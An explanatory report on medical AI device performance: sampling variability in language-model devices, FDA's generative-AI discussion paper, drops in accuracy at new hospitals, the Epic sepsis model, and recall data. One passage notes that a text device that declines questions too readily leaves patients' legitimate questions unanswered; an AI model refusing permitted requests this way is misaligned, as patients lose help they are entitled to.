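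Whether refusing to score poor images helps patients depends on whether those patients then see a specialist. Suppose that 100 patients have retinopathy and that 20 of them have poor images. The device finds 90% of cases in good images, so it finds 72. If it refuses the other 20 patients and half of them see a specialist who diagnoses them correctly, the clinic finds 82 cases in total. If all 20 see the specialist, the total is 92. A device that instead scored the poor images with a sensitivity of 60% would bring the total to 84, but 8 patients with retinopathy would receive a negative result.

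A refusal is more dangerous if it looks to the user like a normal result. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the program did not mark a 65-year-old man's lesion of 39,810 cubic millimetres in any of the four versions of the scan, because it treats anything larger than 30,000 cubic millimetres as a mass, not a nodule. A radiologist could hardly miss a lesion of that size, but a clinic that relied on the program alone might.

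### What makers can work out in advance

The effects of prevalence and missing values are the easiest to predict. A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its patients can calculate the PPV from the published sensitivity and specificity, if these hold for its patients and equipment. Makers can test the effect of missing values by removing or replacing each input in stored records and counting how many results change. The rate of refused images is harder to predict from an archive because it depends on the lighting, the camera and the staff, but a short trial in the clinic can measure it.

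To predict the effect of a new scanner, makers need images of the same patients or tissue from both scanners. Simulations can be misleading. Soliman's simulated kernel change altered nodule diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change did, but altered the image's fine texture much less. The image file may not show a difference in processing either. In scans of a test object, the file listed the kernel as "STANDARD" for reconstructions with measurably different pixels.

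Soliman compared the features that the nodule detector computed from images with soft and sharp kernels, using scans from four manufacturers. Changing the kernel shifted the features in nearly the same direction for all four. Device makers could therefore use findings from one manufacturer's scanner to learn something about another's before testing it, although the number of results that change may differ between the two.

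Inputs outside the training range are the hardest to prepare for. Makers can check for impossible values and list the ages, scanners and wards that the training data covered. They can also run the model on unusual cases, but only those they think of, and they can't judge from the score alone whether it is right.

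## Devices built on language models and other generative models

The devices described so far return a score, a category or an outline on an image. A device built on a generative model produces text or images instead. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's definition of such models, which "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content. The same input can lead to different outputs, and the inputs are also much harder to predict.

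### How a language model writes

A language model is a classifier whose categories are words (or pieces of words). It scores every candidate for the next word, given the text so far. Developers train it with the same loop as other neural networks, using the word that came next in an existing text as the label. To write an answer, the software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one word at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

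The conversion includes a setting called the temperature, T. If the candidates have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of the first one is

p₁ = e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + …)

Suppose a patient has described a symptom and the model's answer so far is "You should see a doctor". The next word can only be "today", which has a score of 2, or "tomorrow", which has a score of 1.

| Temperature | "Today" | "Tomorrow" |
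|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At a temperature of 1, about a quarter of patients who type exactly the same message will read "tomorrow". Locking the model does not prevent this, because its parameters and scores are the same in every row.

Small chances of picking a less likely word add up over a long answer. If the software picks the most likely word 99% of the time, it will do so throughout a 200-word answer only 13% of the time. Most of the substitutions are harmless, such as "physician" instead of "doctor". But each word becomes part of the input for the next, so an early change can lead to different advice.

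Image generators often start from random noise and remove it step by step, so different noise produces a different image. In medicine, such a model can turn a quick, noisy scan into a clean one. The clean scan may show a plausible detail that isn't in the patient's body, and another AI device may then use that scan as input.

### Repeating the same question

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models defines repeatability as the consistency of answers under identical conditions, and reproducibility as their consistency when conditions change. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, found problems with both when it used GPT-4 to assess 72 genetics articles that experts had already labelled. Consecutive runs on the same articles gave different results, and performance also changed over time. These results show why one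 run of a test is not enough, but they are not a guide to how much current models vary, because GPT-4 is several generations old.

Suppose two devices each answer 80% of test questions correctly. The first has an 80% chance of being right on each question. The second is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Testers can't tell the devices apart by running each question once, but they can by running it five times. Taking the majority answer raises the first device's accuracy to 94% and leaves the second's at 80%. The second device is perfectly repeatable, but its errors will recur for every patient who asks one of the questions it gets wrong.

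Testers must ask the same question many times to find rare errors. If a device gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers to a certain question, a tester who asks it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. If a million patients asked that question, about 1,000 would receive dangerous advice.

### Why a temperature of zero is not a complete solution

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the word with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. On the shared computers that run large models, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If two words have almost equal scores,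 a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

A device may also look up the date, the patient's record or a medical website before it answers, so the model can receive different inputs even when two messages are identical.

A temperature of zero can make a device more sensitive to wording, even if it always gives the same answer to the same message. Suppose that rephrasing the patient's message changes the score of "today" from 2 to 1.4 and that of "tomorrow" from 1 to 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the chance of "today" falls from 73% to 45%. At zero, the advice changes from "today" to "tomorrow" for every patient who uses the second phrasing. A consistent output can hide how close the alternative was, just as the absence of an alert can hide a score just below the threshold.

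### Wording, irrelevant details and patients' own descriptions

A doctor would normally treat "my chest feels tight" and "I have tightness in my chest" as the same complaint, but they are different inputs to a language model. Misspelling a drug name or mentioning a holiday also changes the input, and the software may divide the misspelled name into different pieces. A model may well handle such messages correctly, because training texts contain many misspellings and digressions. Developers can't determine whether it does by inspecting the parameters, so they have to test it, as they do with a deep network's response to a new scanner.

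The test has to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose a device answers "urgent" 90% of the time for one phrasing and 55% of the time for another (invented figures). If a tester runs each phrasing once, the answers will differ 46% of the time. But two runs of the first phrasing will also differ 18% of the time, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that wording matters. With 20 runs of each, the tester might count 18 urgent answers against 11. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time.

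Patients' own descriptions differ from test questions in content as well as style. A test question might describe a "58-year-old man, two hours of chest pressure spreading to the left arm". Someone has already asked about the arm and left out irrelevant details, such as what the man ate. The man himself might write that he has felt odd since eating a curry, and not mention his arm.

Suppose that a device is right on 95% of written cases. Of the patients who use it, 60% mention the decisive symptom, and the device is right for 90% of them. The other 40% don't mention it, and the device is right for half of them. Its accuracy in use is then

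0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

Most of the lost accuracy in this invented example comes from missing information, so more medical knowledge would not restore it, but a follow-up question about the arm might. To measure how well the device asks such questions, testers need conversations in which it can ask them, rather than a set of finished cases.

### Why the intended inputs are hard to define

The Sepsis ImmunoScore has 22 named inputs, but a text device has no comparable list, because each user decides what to mention, in which language and in how much detail. This is a greater difficulty than the number of possible messages. Chest X-rays also have more possible versions than anyone could test, but a device maker can specify adults, frontal views and certain machines, then collect a sample that fits. Users of a text device can also change the task, for example by first asking what a blood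 test measures and then asking whether to stop taking a medicine.

In a conversation, the inputs also depend on the device. A patient's second message responds to the device's first answer, so two versions of a model will receive different messages even from identical patients. Changing the model therefore changes the distribution of its inputs, written P(X) in the notation for dataset shift, and stored conversations with the old version are an imperfect test of the new one.

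A maker can narrow the range by restricting the device to one task and having it decline other questions. Users may still push a conversation beyond that limit, on purpose or by accident, and a device that declines too readily will leave patients' legitimate questions unanswered. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA acknowledges that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices.

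### When a supplier changes the model

The maker of a locked classifier holds the model's parameters, but a text device may send each message to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained and runs. That company can change the parameters, the hidden instructions that precede the user's message, or the filters that block certain answers. Any of these changes can alter the device's advice even though its maker has changed nothing, and can introduce new errors, as the update to the mammography device Transpara did. Transpara's maker chose that update, but a maker that relies on another company's model may not know when it changes.

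One safeguard is a contract that keeps a particular version available and requires notice of changes. Innolitics, a consultancy whose customers are device makers, recommends this to them in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The contract only postpones the problem if the supplier eventually retires that version.

Innolitics had also asked the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. If a device has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 test questions correctly, its nightly score will usually vary by chance between 87% and 93%, even if the model hasn't changed. A drop in average accuracy to 88% could therefore go unnoticed on a single night, although the average of ten nights would reveal it. The test also can't detect a change that affects only questions outside the set.

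### Which generative devices the FDA has authorised

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also found no sign of one. But according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the FDA cleared UpDoc's diabetes app in December 2025, and the company describes it as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

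The language model's role in the app reconciles the two accounts. Patients report their blood glucose to the app by voice or text and receive insulin instructions. Steptoe explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service" but never mentions a language model. The evidence it describes consists of usability studies and software documentation, with no clinical study.

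Keeping the dose calculation separate prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but an error in the conversation could still affect the result. For example, a doctor's plan might add two units of insulin when fasting glucose is above 130. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the software records 180, the algorithm will follow the rule and add two units that the patient's actual reading did not call for. The app can also accept readings directly from a glucose meter, which avoids this risk. UpDoc's authorised plan for future changes requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic. The changes listed in the summary do not include replacing the language model.

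The count also depends on what people mean by "generative". *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that more than 100 devices used AI to generate data, although none used a large language model. The FDA's definition of generative AI covers AI that generates images, so some of these devices might fit it even though the agency does not count them as generative AI.

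Several products that would do more than UpDoc's have a breakthrough designation, which gives a maker closer contact with the FDA but no permission to sell the device. Cognita's chest X-ray model, which drafts radiology reports, had received one by March 2026. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that preliminary data showed an 18% gain in reading efficiency. That figure does not measure how often the drafts were wrong or whether radiologists noticed the errors. Aidoc (2026) announced a designation for a similar product in June, and the Congressional Research Service mentions one for a patient-facing application from RecovryAI.

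Patients can also encounter generative AI that has no authorisation. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot, TEMPO, that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

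It proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports these examples from the paper:

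| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care; how to adjust insulin |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would not treat advice as less directive just because it includes "talk to your doctor". It would also assess whole conversations, since one that begins with general information can end with a recommendation to act. It would treat unnecessary referrals as harmful. If 20 of 1,000 users with chest pain need emergency care, a device that sends all 1,000 to hospital misses none of the 20, but 98% of its referrals are unnecessary.

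The FDA proposes testing these devices much as medicine assesses doctors, with standard examinations followed by supervised practice. The examinations would be benchmarks, fixed sets of tests that don't involve patient care. One of the ten proposed elements covers repeated runs, rephrased questions, the order of the inputs and long conversations. Another covers dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Makers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as conversations with trained actors or "shadow" use, in which the software records its answers but clinicians don't see them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that makers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it.

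A foundation model may have been trained on the questions in a public benchmark, and the device maker can't easily rule out this leakage. Free-text responses are also hard to grade because a question can have many acceptable answers. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025) divides evaluation methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by another model, and discusses the trade-off between rigour and practicality.

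Using a model as the grader is cheap, but it has the same problem with rare cases as the programs that extract labels from radiologists' reports. If 20 of 1,000 answers are unsafe and the grader classifies 95% of both safe and unsafe answers correctly, it will flag 19 unsafe answers and 49 safe ones, so the measured rate of unsafe answers will be 6.8% instead of 2%. Human experts would need to check at least a sample of its decisions. The FDA would require the grader, whether a model or a human expert, to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer.

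The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to changes made by a supplier. It also suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to these files in their own applications. Innolitics points out that the FDA recognises the developers' "limited incentive to disclose".

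### What commenters supported and disputed

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It worries that a small difference in classification could greatly change the requirements, which would encourage makers to design around the boundaries. For example, "consider seeing a doctor" and "see a doctor this week" might fall on different sides of the line between informing and directing.

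The Chamber also disputes the FDA's approach to devices for patients. The FDA may apply stronger controls to these devices because patients have less expertise to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The Chamber argues that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the clinical action. Its example of a lower-risk tool gives a patient information to discuss at a later appointment, where a clinician could catch a mistake. That safeguard is absent when a patient changes a dose at home, so the FDA's concern still applies in such cases.

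The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because a general label could imply human-like ability, and prefers to test specific tasks. The concern is reasonable. A doctor who passes a written examination can usually also notice that a patient looks ill or ask for missing information, but a model's examination score is not evidence that it can do either.

Commenters also disagree about how much evidence makers should need before sale. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of a model and one group of patients. The change would also save money for the companies Innolitics advises, and would expose patients to failures that a larger study might have found first. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar terms for other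 devices but has been reluctant to apply them.

Someone also has to do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". A vendor that rents its foundation model may itself depend on another company to disclose what has changed.

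Lenz's main criticism is that the discussion paper covers how to test generative devices, but not how to write a specification for a device whose inputs are open-ended and whose outputs vary. The specification states what the device must do, and a maker normally uses it to set the pass mark for a test.

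## How much performance changes in practice

A 2022 review examined how 86 deep learning algorithms in radiology performed on data from new hospitals. It found that 81% did worse on this data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC, according to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025). If new hospitals made no difference, about half would still have done worse by chance, so 81% is good evidence of a real loss. But about three quarters of the algorithms lost less than 0.10, or nothing.

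External validation was rare at first. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep learning studies published from 2015 to 2019, found that only 77 had validated their results externally. Almost all of the 535 were retrospective, meaning they used stored records.

### Imaging models at new hospitals

Suleman and colleagues looked for studies of CT and MRI models, published from 2022 to June 2025, that reported results on both the original hospitals' data and outside data. They screened 318 titles and abstracts and rejected 211 because the study had no external validation. Only six studies met all their criteria, all of them retrospective. One tested a device with a CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe. These are the results of the five studies that reported AUROC, sensitivity or specificity:

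| Task | AUROC, original and new data | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer on MRI (CE-marked device) | 0.95 → 0.91 | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| COVID-19 and influenza on chest CT | 0.91 → 0.90 | 88% → 83% | 87% → 91% |
| Recurrent cancer of the nasopharynx on MRI | 0.92 → 0.88 | 80% → 74% | 91% → 93% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI | 0.95 → 0.93 | | |
| Neck fractures on CT | | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

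The sixth model, which classifies bone tumours on CT, had an accuracy of 92.3% on the original data and 91.1% at other hospitals.

AUROC fell by a median of about 0.03. The reviewers conclude that specificity falls more than sensitivity, but this conclusion depends on a single study. Of the four studies that reported both measures, specificity rose in two and barely changed in a third. In the fourth, the fracture model, which had won a competition, was tested on 100 older trauma patients, half of whom had a fracture. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 50 patients without a fracture, compared with the 3 expected from its original specificity. Age-related changes in the spine or the quality of the scans may explain the difference.

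How developers train a model can affect its performance more than moving it to a new hospital. The multiple sclerosis model scored 0.93 on outside data when its developers added synthetic images of lesions to the training set, and 0.84 when they did not.

*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, an older meta-analysis, also found a gap of 0.03. The pooled AUROC was 0.93 in 15 studies that tested models on data like their training data, and 0.90 in eight studies with external validation. Sensitivity was lower with external validation (83% compared with 89%), but specificity was about the same. The two groups of studies mostly tested different models, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much any one model's performance would drop.

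These averages come mainly from research models that someone chose to test elsewhere and publish. They also combine two kinds of drop in performance. A model may really do worse on unfamiliar scans, or its original result may have been inflated by leakage or a shortcut, as with the pneumonia network that could recognise the hospital.

### Four systems after deployment

A model can also get worse over time at the same hospital. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in clinical use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the systems' parameters, inputs or thresholds during that time. Together, the systems made about 1.8 million predictions.

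System A predicts whether a ward patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, using laboratory results and other records. System D uses measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. The calibration slope, b in the earlier formula for correcting displayed risks, is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the displayed risks are too extreme.

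| System | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A's AUROC fell by 0.04, so it misranked four more of every 100 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Its calibration changed more, ending with a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. These values are close to those of the invented hospital, where a displayed risk of 80% meant a true risk of about 64%.

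In Systems A and B, calibration also declined first. After six months their AUROCs had hardly changed, but both calibration slopes had dropped by 0.13. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this decline. System D, by contrast, had the largest loss of AUROC and the smallest loss of calibration. System C still ranked patients about as well as before, since the small drop in its AUROC is within the margin of error.

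Kopanitsa compared the monthly calibration slopes with other changes at the organisation. Missing inputs and late data were much more strongly associated with the decline than patients' demographics. For System A, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for late data and −0.05 for demographics, where 0 means no association. Changes in the outcome's frequency were modestly associated with the decline in Systems A and B (−0.18 and −0.16). In repeat analyses with 12 different sets of assumptions, more missing data was associated with worse calibration every time. The coefficient for demographics had the expected sign in only six, as would be likely if there were no relationship.

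These are associations, and each system supplied at most about two dozen monthly values. Something else, such as a new version of the hospital's record software, might have caused both the missing inputs and the poorer calibration. The systems may also have affected their own results. If System A warns that a patient is deteriorating and doctors treat the patient in time to avoid intensive care, the data record a false alarm, which makes calibration appear worse. Kopanitsa acknowledges this possibility but did not model it.

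The study is also hard to generalise from. All four systems belonged to one organisation, and Kopanitsa does not name them or their makers. The study excluded systems that had been retrained or given new thresholds, so the results describe what happens when nobody intervenes.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic's own tests at three sites put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. An external test in 2021 found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

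Later tests confirmed that the model did worse than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Results differed between hospitals by far more than chance would explain. The lowest AUROC in external tests was 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, and the highest was 0.83.

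*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons. One is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection. Another is that Epic had compared the model's predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria for sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version was trained on an international clinical definition of sepsis. It uses a series of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the previous trees, instead of the first version's logistic regression with fixed weights. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records.

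Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. All four had retrained the new version locally. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC, new version | Threshold (0–100) | Visits with sepsis | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
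| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version was better at every site than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Local retraining may account for part of the improvement, because the old version wasn't retrained locally. The new version did nearly as well when predicting sepsis before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

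The differences between hospitals remain large. A score of 20 would raise an alert in Michigan but not at the other three hospitals. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

The 60% figure also leaves out some of the earliest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. The excluded patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. However, doctors had probably recognised many of these cases without the model.

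### One model, two very different accuracies

The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so its measured accuracy depends on which scores researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated its accuracy in two ways for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They used the model's second version without local retraining, and doctors did not see the scores.

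The usual method counts one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one.

For the second method, the researchers checked at each hour of the stay whether each patient's highest score from the previous two hours predicted the onset of sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

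The first method overstates the model's performance because the score to count is chosen after the outcome is known. It also leaves out false alerts that came long before a patient developed sepsis. The second method is closer to what a doctor experiences, but it may understate performance because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model's scores were highest in the first two hours. The second method doesn't count any accuracy the model gains from scoring patients higher during this early period.

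Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions of sepsis within the next four hours and found higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.86. Local retraining and the different way of combining the hours may both have contributed. Even so, doctors at their four sites would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing the model for a while after each alert to reduce the total number. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing it for eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. A false alert soon after a patient arrives can silence the model just when the patient begins to develop sepsis. Hospitals therefore have to test the alert settings as well as the model.

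The Boston results also varied by age. The AUROC was 0.86 or 0.87 for younger and middle-aged patients but only 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Devices and models that held up

The CE-marked prostate device transferred well. Its AUROC fell by 0.04 on new data, but its sensitivity and specificity each changed by only one percentage point, so a hospital that used the same threshold would have seen almost the same error rates. Suleman and colleagues attribute this to the device's development with data from many centres. The bone tumour model, which also lost little accuracy, was developed in the same way. With only six studies, this explanation is plausible but untested.

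The evidence is broader for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina that can destroy central vision. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* pooled studies of models that detect it in photographs of the eye:

| Studies | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With external validation | 9 | 91% | 94% |
| Without external validation | 5 | 90% | 91% |
| Prospective | 4 | 89% | 97% |
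| Retrospective | 10 | 91% | 91% |
| High-income countries | 11 | 91% | 92% |
| Low- and middle-income countries | 3 | 90% | 95% |

Chance could explain each of these differences. Prospective studies enroll new patients instead of using an archive, so they are more likely to include the poor photographs and unusual cases that a clinic sees. The pooled sensitivity in the four prospective studies could be anywhere from 72% to 96%, so a real loss of sensitivity is possible. Six of the studies involved vendors, so the table covers commercial products as well as research models.

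In breast screening, Transpara and Google's mammography system both did well on the large archives described earlier, but Google's system recalled too many women when two services later ran it with an old threshold. Archive studies also don't show how radiologists respond to a device's findings. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reviewed 13 studies of AI for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles. Eight of the studies tested models on outside data from a total of 12,680 patients, but only one of the 13 was prospective.

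### What makers test before authorisation

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The pathway doesn't require a prospective study in patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the public summaries of only 53% of 691 devices included any details of a study. Six devices had a randomised trial. Of the studies with a stated method of data collection, 83% were purely retrospective.

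The median study had 300 participants. If 30 of them were ill and a device detected 27, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. A study of that size could easily miss the performance losses typically seen in external validation. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of applications had no clinical test and relied instead on similarity to an earlier device.

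Even an accurate device may not help patients, for example if doctors ignore its alerts or if earlier diagnosis doesn't change the treatment. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for 34 of 1,357 authorised devices. The trials for 28 of these devices measured accuracy or another indirect result, those for three measured effects on the work process, and those for only three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial of any kind.

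The count of three devices tested on patient outcomes is probably too low. Abulibdeh's team found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which makers submit before a device goes on sale. These summaries would usually not include trials that a university or health service ran afterwards, which may be why companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials it found. The team also ran an automated search of the medical literature by device name, which could miss papers that describe a product without naming it.

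### How often makers recall AI devices

A recall can mean taking a device off the market or correcting it in place, for instance with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that makers had recalled 60 of 950 authorised devices (6.3%). It counts 182 recall events, with a fault that affected several devices counted once for each device. Of these events, 43% took place within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

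Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 43 recalled devices among 903, or 4.8%. Both studies examined whether makers were more likely to recall devices that had not been tested in patients. In the data of Ren and colleagues, the raw difference is large:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
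| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty. But they did not adjust for whether the device included hardware or was only software. In the other study, makers had recalled 12.1% of devices with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, part of the apparent benefit of validation comes from this difference.

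Ren and colleagues did allow for hardware, and the link became much weaker. At any given time, devices with no information about a study were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes a ratio of 1, or no difference. The researchers still count this as an association because they required an 80% probability that the true ratio is above 1. It is reasonable to suspect a link, but 43 recalls are too few to settle whether there is one.

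Reported studies can also lack thoroughness. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* looked at the same 903 devices and found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study. The study design was public for only four of these, and only two had results by age.

### Why recalls rarely identify the learned rule

The recall figures don't show how often the model itself was at fault. Of the 182 events Lee and colleagues counted, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. This group would include a learned rule that fails on a new scanner, but also a faulty sensor or a unit conversion mistake.

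The FDA's database also gives a root cause for each recall, based mainly on the manufacturer's own investigation. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls of AI devices. The most common causes were "software design" (42%) and "under investigation by firm" (23%). None of the categories refers to a trained model or its training data, so "software design" could cover both a programming error that displays the wrong patient's name and a model that relies on chest drains.

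Other categories can hide a model's failure altogether. Ren and colleagues also collected reports of problems with the devices. Among recalled devices, the most frequent type of problem was "usage", which includes using a device in ways the maker did not expect. If a clinic ran an adult sepsis model on a two-year-old and got a wrong score, the error might be attributed to how the clinic used the model, even though the immediate cause was that nobody had fitted the model to children. The researchers suggest that some usage problems arise when clinics use devices in settings unlike those of the original tests.

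### What adverse-event reports leave out

Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and most reports concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app. The makers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that the products are especially unsafe. The database also doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

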